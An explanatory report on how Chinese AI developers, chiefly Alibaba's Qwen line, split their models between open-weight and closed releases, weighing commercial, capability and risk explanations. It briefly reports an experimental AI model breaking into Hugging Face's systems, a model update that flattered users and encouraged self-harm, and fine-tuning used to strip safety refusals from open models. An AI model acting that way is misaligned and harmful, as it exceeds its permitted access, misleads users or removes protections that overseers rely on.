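# Why Chinese AI labs release some models openly and keep others closed

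## What does it mean to keep some models open and others closed?

Chinese AI companies release some language models openly, as files that anyone can download and run, and keep others closed, offering them only as a service on their own servers. Several companies do both at once. Alibaba has published many models in its Qwen family but kept its strongest line, Qwen-Max, closed from January 2025 until August 2026. It then released one Max model for download, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as a strategic shift, but closed the next one in November. ByteDance keeps its Doubao flagships closed and publishes a separate open model.

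*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US congressional commission on economic and security relations with China (USCC), reports that most Chinese labs release their models for download. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla study which found that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were downloadable Chinese ones. Closed models therefore look like the exception that needs explaining, but open releases need explaining too, because a company that has spent heavily on training a model has an obvious reason not to give it away.

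### Weights, APIs and the word "open"

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The program that runs them is comparatively short and fairly standard, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an app or an API run by the developer or its partners. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text to a model on someone else's machines and receive text back, usually at a price per token (a word or piece of a word).

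Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", which Hall describes as an "imprecise but evocative shorthand". Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, under a licence with few conditions. An open-source language model would likewise come with its training data and training code, but developers rarely release either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that Meta's Llama models usually don't count as open source because, although anyone can download them, they have a restrictive licence and no training code. Someone with only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot repeat its training.

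The weights matter most to the question of why labs publish or withhold models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open if its developer releases the weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai wrote the framework.

Many Chinese models have two sizes, a total parameter count and an active count. In a "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The active count includes only the parameters used for any one token. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), lists one of the large open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family at 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active,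 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 at a trillion total and 32 billion active. Names often include both figures, so "397B-A17B" in Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* means 397 billion total and 17 billion active.

The total parameter count determines how much hardware a host needs, because the router may select any of the experts and so all of them have to sit in memory. The active count roughly determines how much computation each token takes. Chinese developers like the design because it gets more performance out of limited computing power, and US export controls have left them short of advanced chips. Anyone may download an open trillion-parameter model, but at one byte per parameter it fills about a terabyte of memory, which is too much for a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) puts at 2.8 trillion parameters, would need nearly three times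 as much.

### The range between open and closed

Release is a matter of degree. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access, from systems that nobody outside the developer can touch to fully open ones. Most of the Chinese releases fit into five forms, running roughly from closed to open:

- API only: outsiders can send requests but never hold the weights, as with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes, are not open.
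- Delayed release: the developer offers the model through an API first and publishes the weights days or weeks later.
- Weights under a restrictive licence: anyone can download the model, but the terms forbid some uses, as when Alibaba limited a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to research.
- Weights of a version with fewer functions: the public gets a plainer model than paying customers do, or one that the developer trained without material for a dangerous skill (a reduced-capability release).
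- Weights under a permissive licence: anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, as with DeepSeek-R1.

The order is approximate because the forms of release differ in more than one respect. A restrictive licence limits commercial rivals, whose lawyers take it seriously, but does little for safety because criminals mostly ignore it. Removing a dangerous skill from a model may drive away few customers and still limit what an attacker can do with the files.

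A developer has a mixed portfolio when it offers models at several of these levels of openness. According to *Alibaba Expands Qwen3 Family*, the Qwen3 family combined a closed trillion-parameter Max model with an open-weight model for images and video.

### What publication changes for safety

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw that model. A lab can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't recall them once people have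 downloaded them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the files, which will stop many casual users, but copies already on other people's machines will remain.

Publishing a model also stops the developer from seeing what people do with it. A company that runs an API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. Tse and colleagues note that once people run the model on their own hardware, the developer can neither observe misuse nor trace it to a source.

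Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A user with the weights can leave the filters off. Removing the trained refusals takes slightly more work, but a short round of extra training, known as fine-tuning, on a small number of harmful examples can do it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

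Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is appealing because a skill that the model never learned is harder to restore. In some experiments, this filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but a test on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Whether filtering suits hacking knowledge is still an open question, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

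Closed models can also be misused. Users get forbidden answers from them with carefully built prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, which can override refusals as well. Not everyone who downloads an open model can do serious harm with it. The largest models require hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk at the frontier. But they add that one competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for everyone else.

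Openness also has safety benefits. Hall reports that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and tools allow. If a comparable model is already free to download, one more may add little risk, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small additions can build up into a large one. Tse and colleagues conclude that, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, a level of dangerous capability that is tolerable behind an API may be too high for open release. The release threshold, the level above which a lab would not publish weights, should therefore be lower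 than the limit for a hosted service.

### What it changes for business

Under a permissive licence, any company with enough hardware can host the model and sell access to it without paying the lab that trained it. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its own cloud service in South Africa. Competition among hosts pushes the price of access towards the cost of running the machines, so the lab has to recover the cost of training some other way.

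A company that rents out computers has a fairly clear way to profit from open models. Open weights attract developers and draw their work onto Alibaba Cloud, where Alibaba charges for computing even if the model is free, as The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* explains. Start-ups have less to sell, but Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* gives two reasons for them to release weights. Openness brings attention that helps them find investors and staff, and a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. A lab that cannot meet the demand for its model gives up less by letting others host it. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, add two more motives, national prestige and a wish to undercut the American labs' paid models.

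When Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, it was still unclear whether any of this would be profitable in the long run. They found developers relying on indirect income, hoping that users of the free models would later buy something else.

### The developers

The eight companies that matter most here differ in what else they sell. Four are large internet firms with a cloud business and mass-market apps. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is China's leading cloud provider and also runs shopping platforms and a chatbot app. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, runs the Doubao chatbot and sells its models through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large cloud business, and develops the Hunyuan models. Baidu runs a search engine and a cloud business, and its chief executive was among China's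 strongest advocates of closed models until the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

The other four are younger companies without a large cloud of their own. DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, has a widely used chatbot app but is best known for its open models. Moonshot, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models and chatbot. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and develops the GLM models, mainly for businesses and programmers. MiniMax builds language models and consumer apps for AI companions and video.

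### Three explanations

On the commercial explanation, a developer keeps closed what it can sell and releases what helps it sell something else. Companies should then make different choices. A firm with a cloud business or a popular app has customers for a closed flagship, while a start-up short of chips may gain more from attention. Choices should also change with the market. A lab would open a model when free rivals have already made it hard to charge for, and close one when customers are willing to pay. Dangerous skills should make no difference except where they affect sales. The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any decision after the fact. Alibaba, for example, can make money from a closed flagship, and from an open one too if customers rent its machines to run it. Testing the explanation requires evidence such as prices, revenue or licence terms that stop rivals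 from hosting the model.

If labs decide by capability, they close their best model and open the rest. Each lab's closed model should then outscore its open models of the same date, and an old flagship might be opened once a better one replaces it. A lab that published its strongest model while holding back a weaker one would break this pattern. Labs withhold a high-scoring model because its capability brings in money, would give away a lead, or poses a danger, not merely because it scores well. Capability is still worth testing separately, since outsiders can measure it far more easily than they can see a company's accounts or internal safety tests.

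If labs decide what to release based on risk, their decisions should depend on each model's particular skills. A model that is good at breaking into computer systems, or at helping someone make a pathogen, would stay closed, come out late or come out without that skill, even if it sold poorly. The lab would have no safety reason to hold back a lucrative model with no dangerous abilities. We would also expect the lab to run tests before release, to delay release for as long as the tests last, and perhaps to say publicly that possible harm decided whether, when or in what form the weights came out. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, fits this description. Tse and colleagues write that the company cited dual-use risks (the same skills serve attack and defence), gave vetted security partners access first, opened the API later and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.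 Z.ai staff helped write that account, so it is the developer's own version of events.

The three explanations often predict the same decisions. The most capable model is often the one customers will pay most for and the one that could do the most harm, so a single closed flagship is consistent with all three. A delayed open release is just as ambiguous, since a few weeks of API-only access give a lab time for safety tests and a few weeks of sales before other hosts can compete. A lab's response to its rivals may not help much either, because when another developer publishes a comparable model, the lab can charge less for its closed model and opening it adds less risk. Cases where the explanations predict different decisions are more useful, such as a model that sells well and can do little harm, or one with a dangerous skill that a lab publishes anyway.

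## Which Qwen models has Alibaba opened and which has it kept closed?

Alibaba releases its Qwen models in generations, from Qwen2.5 at the start of 2025 to Qwen4 at the end of 2026, with several models in each. A model's name usually indicates whether outsiders can download it. Max is the top tier and Plus the one below it, and both usually run only on Alibaba's servers. Most models with a parameter count in the name, such as Qwen3.6-27B, can be downloaded. The count helps people who want to run a model work out whether it will fit in memory. VL ("vision-language") models take images and video, and Omni models also handle sound.

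The table gives the main releases from the first Max model to December 2026.

| Model | Date | Parameters (total / active) | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | not stated | closed | proprietary |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235B / 22B | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | over 1T / not stated | closed | proprietary |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | September 2025 | 235B / 22B | open | Apache 2.0 |
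| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | September 2025 | 30B / 3B | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397B / 17B | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | about 1 April 2026 | not stated | closed | proprietary |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | early April 2026 | not stated | closed | proprietary |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35B / 3B | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 2026 | not stated | closed | proprietary |
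| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 27B (dense) | open | free download |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | not stated | closed | proprietary |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026, weights about a week later | 2.4T / 95B | open, text only | custom |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27B (dense) | open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 2 September 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | closed | proprietary |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | 2.4T / 71B, plus 328B of embeddings | closed | proprietary |
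| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December 2026 | 35B / 3B | open | Apache 2.0 |

If the September update of Qwen3.8-Max counts as the same model, Alibaba has launched six Max models and published the weights of one.

### From Qwen2.5-Max to Qwen3.5

Alibaba began its Max line with Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that from then on Alibaba offered its Max models through its API and the Qwen Chat app, and published weights only for smaller models. The largest general-purpose open-weight model in the next generation, Qwen3-235B-A22B, came out in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence.

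Qwen3-Max followed in September. The Daily Star's *Alibaba launches its largest AI model* (2025) says it has more than a trillion parameters, over four times as many as the open Qwen3-235B-A22B, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The announcement, Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025), includes sample code for calling the model through Alibaba's API. At about the same time, Alibaba opened Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which handles images and video as well as text, and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which also takes in audio and can answer in speech. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* lists both under Apache 2.0. It also reports that Qwen3-Max scored just behind the much smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B on an independent index, so it is not obvious that Alibaba was keeping its better model closed.

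Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max without open weights eight months before it launched Qwen3-Max, which was also closed. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, written when Qwen3-Max launched, treats closed weights as normal for the Max line. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, is therefore wrong to call Qwen3-Max the first major Alibaba model to launch without open weights. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* makes a milder version of the same mistake when it dates the closed top-tier models from late 2025.

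Alibaba had sold a closed top model alongside free smaller ones since January 2025, months before Qwen3-Max, and it kept adding to the free ones. An account of its choices therefore has to explain why it does both, rather than why it would have turned away from open releases that autumn.

In February 2026 Alibaba opened Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which had more parameters than any earlier open model in the table. Epoch AI lists the hosted Qwen 3.5 Plus with the same parameter counts, so paying Plus customers were apparently using much the same model that anyone could download.

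### Alibaba closes more of the range

Two months later, Alibaba closed the Plus tier. Jordamøn reports that around the start of April 2026 it launched three closed models in three days: an upgraded image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. It had released the previous Omni model openly as recently as September. These closures were a bigger change than keeping Qwen3-Max closed, because they included kinds of model that Alibaba had previously released openly.

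By January 2026, according to Jordamøn, people had downloaded open Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, and developers had built 113,000 variants of them. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had described local and cloud-hosted models as complementary, since the free ones bring in cloud customers.

Commenting on the April closures, Alibaba said it would continue to offer open-source models in "developer-friendly sizes". It didn't explain why it had closed the other models or specify how large a "developer-friendly" model could be.

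The next two models that Alibaba opened each had less than a tenth of the parameters of the 397-billion-parameter model it had opened in February. Product Hunt's *Qwen3* page lists the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 17 April, the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 22 April and the open Qwen3.6-27B on 23 April, though its dates may trail the actual releases slightly. In a compressed format, models the size of the two open ones can run on one good graphics card, which a 397-billion-parameter model can't.

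Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* introduced the closed model as "our next proprietary model" and did not present this as a departure from past practice. Qwen3.7-Max, which Product Hunt lists on 21 May, was also closed, and Alibaba disclosed neither its parameter count nor its architecture. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from an outside newsletter, notes that Alibaba had also started charging for Qwen Code, a command-line coding tool, and that the Qwen team's leadership had changed. It infers that the company wanted its best models to earn money, which is a reasonable guess, but Alibaba did not state that motive as directly.

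### Video and images

Alibaba also makes a family of video generators called Wan. It published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 in full under Apache 2.0, and Jordamøn counts more than 30 million downloads of the two. Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 were available only through Alibaba Cloud's API. More than 100 developers backed a GitHub post asking whether Alibaba would release the weights of Wan 2.5, but it had not done so by April 2026.

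Alibaba also moved from open to closed releases for still images. The original Qwen-Image remains free to download under Apache 2.0, but the image model that Alibaba launched in April was closed. Jordamøn misdated the first closed Max model and so is not a fully reliable source, but anyone can easily check whether a model's weights are on Hugging Face.

Alibaba gives away a small model from the current generation of Qwen, its language model family, but only an old version of Wan. The free Wan model falls further behind with each new release, and by April 2026 it was three versions behind.

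### Alibaba opens Qwen3.8-Max

On 19 July 2026 the Qwen team announced on X that Qwen 3.8 Max was "launching and going open-weight soon", according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). The post gave the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters and claimed that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better. Moonshot had unveiled the slightly larger Kimi K3 a few days earlier.

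Alibaba first offered the model as a preview to people who used its coding tools or subscribed to its token plan. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that they paid a tenth of the standard price. The full launch came on 3 August (2 August in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, perhaps because of the time difference). Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max*, cites an Alibaba Cloud statement that the weights would follow the next week, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says that they came within a week. Customers therefore had the finished model to themselves for about a week before the open release, or three weeks counting the preview.

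Alibaba published the weights of a more limited version than the one it sold through its API. The API version accepts text, images and video, up to a million tokens at a time, enough for a large codebase or a long set of contracts. The published version accepts only text and does not support the full million tokens.

The loss of vision matters more for Qwen3.8-Max than it might for another model, because Alibaba had trained it to check its own work visually. After writing a web page, for example, the model examines a picture of the result and corrects what looks wrong. The downloadable version can still write the page but can't check how it looks. A rival host also can't use the download alone to offer the image and video analysis that Alibaba sells.

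Alibaba opened the smaller Qwen3.8-27B at the same time, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and it kept all its abilities. The large model had a custom licence that puts conditions on big commercial users. It launched without a technical report or a model card (the document in which a developer describes a model's design and limits). A model card describing how its layers are arranged later appeared with the weights on Hugging Face.

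Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, attributes Alibaba's decision to open its Max model to a change in business strategy. According to Lv, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had shown that cheap open models win users, and Alibaba preferred influence over the coming market for AI agents to the profits of a closed API. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead among open models while Alibaba kept its best models closed.

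Both explanations are plausible, and the timing of the July post, so soon after Kimi K3, supports the second. But neither comes from Alibaba. The company said in its July post that the weights were coming, and in August, according to Avcıoğlu, it said that developers would be able to download the model and run it independently. It gave no reason for the open release in either statement. None of these accounts quotes the company on why it left out vision.

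The published weights also fell behind the API quickly. On 2 September Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max-0902, the same model with further training for coding and office tasks. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) describes it as available through Alibaba's services and API. LLM Reference's *Qwen3.8-Max-0902*, an entry in an independent model catalogue, lists the weights as not released. The catalogue could have missed an unannounced upload, but accounts of the Max line from November still mention only the original August weights.

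So the download matched the hosted model's text abilities for less than a month. The gap after the update was probably small. TechNode reports that the update gained 22 points on a leaderboard for front-end coding, which took it to first place. The leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. If it follows the usual Elo formula, a 22-point lead means voters would prefer the new version to the old one about 53 per cent of the time. Anyone with the August weights and the necessary hardware could also train them further.

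Alibaba continued to publish smaller open models that autumn. Simon Willison, a software developer who tests new models on his blog, tried one of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. Alibaba called it "an early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4". Outsiders could therefore study much of the next generation's design before its flagship went on sale, so Alibaba probably did not close that flagship mainly to keep the architecture secret.

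### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba began a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and made it generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Like the hosted Qwen3.8-Max, it accepts up to a million tokens of text, images and video. People can use it through Alibaba's API and apps, but they cannot download it. Alibaba also doesn't offer fine-tuning of the model in any region, according to TecAdmin, a site for system administrators.

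Alibaba's press release, quoted by TecAdmin, promised that "open-weight, smaller-scale models from the Qwen4 series" would reach developers soon, but gave no names, sizes, licence or date. Park (2026) examined the launch post on the Qwen team's site in detail for Korean developers in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, and found no mention of weights for Qwen4-Max. The post's last paragraph called Max only the first glimpse of Qwen4 and said that smaller models, from the same lineage and the same generation of training methods, would follow as open source. Mynet's Turkish summary, *Claude ve ChatGPT'ye yeni rakip! Qwen4-Max tanıtıldı*, adds that Alibaba would tune each one to its strengths.

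Neither text gave a reason for closing the flagship. Alibaba described safety measures in the model's training, but a developer can take such measures with an open model too.

Size is a poor explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, even though the company had spoken of "developer-friendly sizes" in April. Hardly any developer could run Qwen4-Max at home, but the same is true of Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba opened in August. Each model's main network has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Qwen4-Max uses fewer of them for each token, 71 billion against 95 billion. Qwen4-Max has a further 328 billion parameters in what Alibaba calls n-gram embeddings, which work as a large lookup table for short sequences of tokens and let the model store more while adding very little computation. The table brings the total to about 2.7 trillion, so a host would need somewhat more memory than for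 Qwen3.8-Max but less computing for each token.

Alibaba also described the two models in similar terms. It called Qwen4-Max "the most capable model in the Qwen family to date", and Quartz (2026) reports that it described Qwen3.8-Max in almost the same way at launch. If Alibaba simply closed whichever model was its best at the time, it would have kept both closed.

Press reports of the launch disagreed about what was new. The summary of *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reads, "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed." The plural is wrong if "flagships" means the Max line, where only Qwen3.8-Max was open. It is easier to defend if the word includes Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, the largest general-purpose open models of their generations, but Alibaba was selling a closed Max model alongside Qwen3-235B within months. TecAdmin says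 that Qwen4-Max continues the pattern of earlier Max models such as Qwen3-Max, but leaves out that Alibaba had opened the one immediately before it. After that single exception, Alibaba returned in November to keeping its Max models closed, as it had until May. It has not said what changed between August and November.

Park found no Qwen4 weights of any size on Hugging Face on 17 November. Alibaba released the first on 4 December, 18 days after the launch. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The open Qwen3.6 model from April has the same parameter counts. Qwen4-35B-A3B has under 2 per cent of the parameters of Qwen4-Max, but it uses the new architecture, including the n-gram embeddings.

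Alibaba presented Qwen4-35B-A3B as a model for people to run on their own machines. IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, a Chinese news report of the announcement, says that a compressed version runs on a single graphics card and that Alibaba recommends the model for analysing long documents and searching company records. Alibaba also claimed that the model beats the older Qwen3.8-27B on most tests. merve and Yakefu (2026), in *Welcome Qwen 4*, a post on Hugging Face's blog from the same day, also presented Qwen4 as "on-device" intelligence. Alibaba had promised more than one smaller model, so others may follow. The December announcements did not include the weights of Qwen4-Max.

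Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts images, video and inputs of more than a million tokens. Alibaba had removed or cut back both the vision and the long context when it published Qwen3.8-Max, though Qwen3.8-27B kept its vision. Alibaba is evidently willing to publish both abilities in a small model, so it cannot have objected in August to publishing them in any model. It has not yet published a Max model that has them.

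## How do ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the start-ups divide their models?

Alibaba has so far released a small Qwen4 model openly and kept the largest closed. Other Chinese developers divide their models differently. ByteDance sells one family of language models and trained a separate model to give away. Baidu has published an older generation and keeps the newer one closed. Z.ai publishes its main models but has kept a variant closed. Tencent used to sell its flagships only as a service but now publishes them, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

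### ByteDance

ByteDance sells its main language models under the name Doubao. Caixin Global (2025) described Doubao as closed-source in October 2025, when version 1.6 was current, and ByteDance has kept its 2026 flagships closed too. It released Doubao-Seed-2.0 in February 2026. According to TechNode, ByteDance compared the Pro version with OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, priced it at roughly a tenth of what comparable models cost, and offered it through the Doubao app and Volcano Engine's API.

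ByteDance released Seed 2.1 on 23 June 2026 in two versions, Pro and Turbo. 杨 (2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*) reports that the company added it to the Doubao app and its coding tool TRAE and opened API access. ByteDance marketed the model for work that customers might otherwise hire consultants to do, such as analysing documents and planning projects.

ByteDance's open model is Seed-OSS-36B, which it released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. It has 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance trained it on 12 trillion tokens, a third of what Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025), the model can take in up to 512,000 tokens at once and lets users set how long it reasons before answering.

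Some of the release was plainly meant for researchers. ByteDance published two "base" versions, which have had the main training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. For one of them, the main training included artificial examples of instructions and answers. These examples improved most of the test scores but make it harder to study what later training does, so ByteDance also released a base version trained without them, which paying customers would have little use for. The third version, Instruct, is the finished assistant.

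OpenAI had done much the same about two weeks earlier, when it released gpt-oss and kept its commercial models closed. ByteDance's announcement does not explain how Seed-OSS relates to Doubao, but Jiang reports in *ByteDance unleashes open-source model to challenge AI systems from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud* that the company compared it with its own Seed 1.6, so it evidently regarded the two as different models. Citing its own benchmark results, ByteDance claimed that Seed-OSS matched or beat Seed 1.6 and models of similar size from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. However, a small model can do well on benchmarks without being as useful to a paying customer.

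Training Seed-OSS also gave ByteDance useful experience, whether or not anyone downloaded the model. IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026) prints in full a December 2026 talk by Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training at the company. Zhu said that ByteDance had done the model's main training on Chinese chips, and that the experience would help with larger training runs on the next generation of those chips. He also argued that small models handle everyday tasks well but have limited potential on unusual ones, and that the next Seed generation should have a larger base model. He did not say whether ByteDance would publish it.

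ByteDance promised in August 2025 that the Seed-OSS series would continue. More than 15 months later, Zhu was still citing the 2025 models and named no successor. The other open releases he listed were mostly tools and research projects:

- VeRL, a framework for training models by reinforcement learning, which other developers now use widely
- Ouro, four small language models that test a design in which the same parameters do several rounds of work
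- Protenix and PXDesign, which predict the structure of proteins and design new ones
- ByteQC, a toolkit for calculations in quantum chemistry

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* also lists ByteDance's open models Seed-Coder, which is for programming, and UI-TARS-1.5, which interprets what is on a computer screen. ByteDance keeps its flagship closed but publishes some of its methods. Zhu said that DeepSeek had built on one of them, a way of widening the connections between a network's layers, and used it in its open flagship, DeepSeek V4.

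ByteDance published its software for designing proteins but kept its chatbot's model closed, even though the protein software is at least as obvious a subject for a biological risk review as a general chatbot. This counts against the idea that ByteDance closes whatever is most dangerous. However, its researchers may have judged the protein tools safe, and specialists gain more from them than a novice would.

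Zhu explained why ByteDance builds its own models and refuses to train them on the outputs of rivals' models, but he did not explain why Doubao stays closed. Hugging Face, an outside observer, sees ByteDance as competing through its apps and their large user base while opening selected components. Doubao had more than 100 million daily users in December 2025. This interpretation fits the list of releases well, although a company with that many users could also publish an old Doubao model without losing many of them.

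### Baidu

Baidu was slower to accept open models. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that they would fall further behind closed models, which could earn the money to pay for chips and researchers. In June 2025 Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, which it had launched as a hosted model that March. Stanford HAI's brief *Beyond DeepSeek* treats this as a turn away from a closed strategy.

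Baidu returned to a closed model with ERNIE 5.0, which it unveiled in November 2025. ChinaTalk's April 2026 newsletter article *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* describes the model as closed and built into Baidu's own products. The company had opened older generations, so it currently divides its models by generation, with the newest kept closed.

Baidu may have a policy of publishing each model once it has aged, or it may have tried openness once, in the months after DeepSeek's success, and then gone back to its earlier view. One open generation and one closed one are too few to tell. Still, it looks as if Baidu opened its flagship and then stepped back, at least if ERNIE 4.5 counts as a flagship. That casts doubt on the claim in *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a July 2026 article in The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, that only Alibaba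 had done so.

### Tencent

Tencent moved the other way. In April 2026 ChinaTalk still described its flagship Hunyuan language models as closed and available through Tencent Cloud's API. Tencent now shortens the name to Hy, and on 28 August it launched Hy4 preview, which has 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active. A Tencent press release circulated in early September says the company "released and open-sourced" the model.

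Tencent published the weights of the finished Hy4 on 20 November. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that the whole series was then open, and lists Hy3 preview, Hy3, Hy4 preview, Hy4 and Hy4 flash. "The whole series" therefore leaves out the Hunyuan flagships that came before Hy3 preview. Since the list includes Hy3 models, the change probably did not begin with Hy4. If ChinaTalk was right about April, Tencent changed course between then and the end of August.

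Tencent's reason for opening Hy4 is harder to establish than the date. Tencent (2026) presented openness as settled policy, announcing that publishing Hy4's weights would reinforce "its commitment to responsible open-source AI development", and did not explain why it had kept earlier flagships closed. Its advertising hints at a reason. The company claimed that Hy4 had joined the world's leading open models but conceded, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布，号称首次跻身最强开源模型之列、为真实生产力而生*, that it remained considerably behind the best closed models. A closed Hy4 would have been one more hosted model behind the leaders. ChinaTalk had made this point about Chinese labs in general, arguing that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for.

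Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November through Tencent Cloud, the marketplace OpenRouter and several of its own apps, at the same API price as the preview. It made the model available to download 16 days later. The weights of the cheaper Hy4 flash came out on 18 November, only two days after that model reached Tencent's apps and API, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

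A longer delay for the stronger model could reflect more safety testing, and Tencent did publish a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) with the Hy4 weights. It could equally reflect a wish to sell the better model for longer. The delay could also be technical, because the free programs that serve models to users have to support a new model's design before people can run it efficiently. Tencent was working with the developers of two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, before it released the weights. By comparison, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max ten days after the full launch, going by the date of 13 August in Lv (2026), *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

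Tencent withheld less than Alibaba had. It released Hy4 and Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0 instead of a custom licence. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that developers can download and deploy Hy4 themselves. According to the headline, the published weights have a million-token context, whereas Alibaba had shortened the context in its downloadable version.

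On 16 November, Alibaba made the closed Qwen4-Max generally available. Tencent launched Hy4 flash the same day, published its weights two days later, and released the Hy4 weights that Friday. Both companies run large clouds and have popular apps, so having those businesses does not by itself determine whether a developer opens its flagship.

### Z.ai

Z.ai made an exception for GLM-5-Turbo, which it announced as a closed model in spring 2026. ChinaTalk grouped it with the models Alibaba closed in April and concluded that Chinese labs were turning to closed releases because they needed money.

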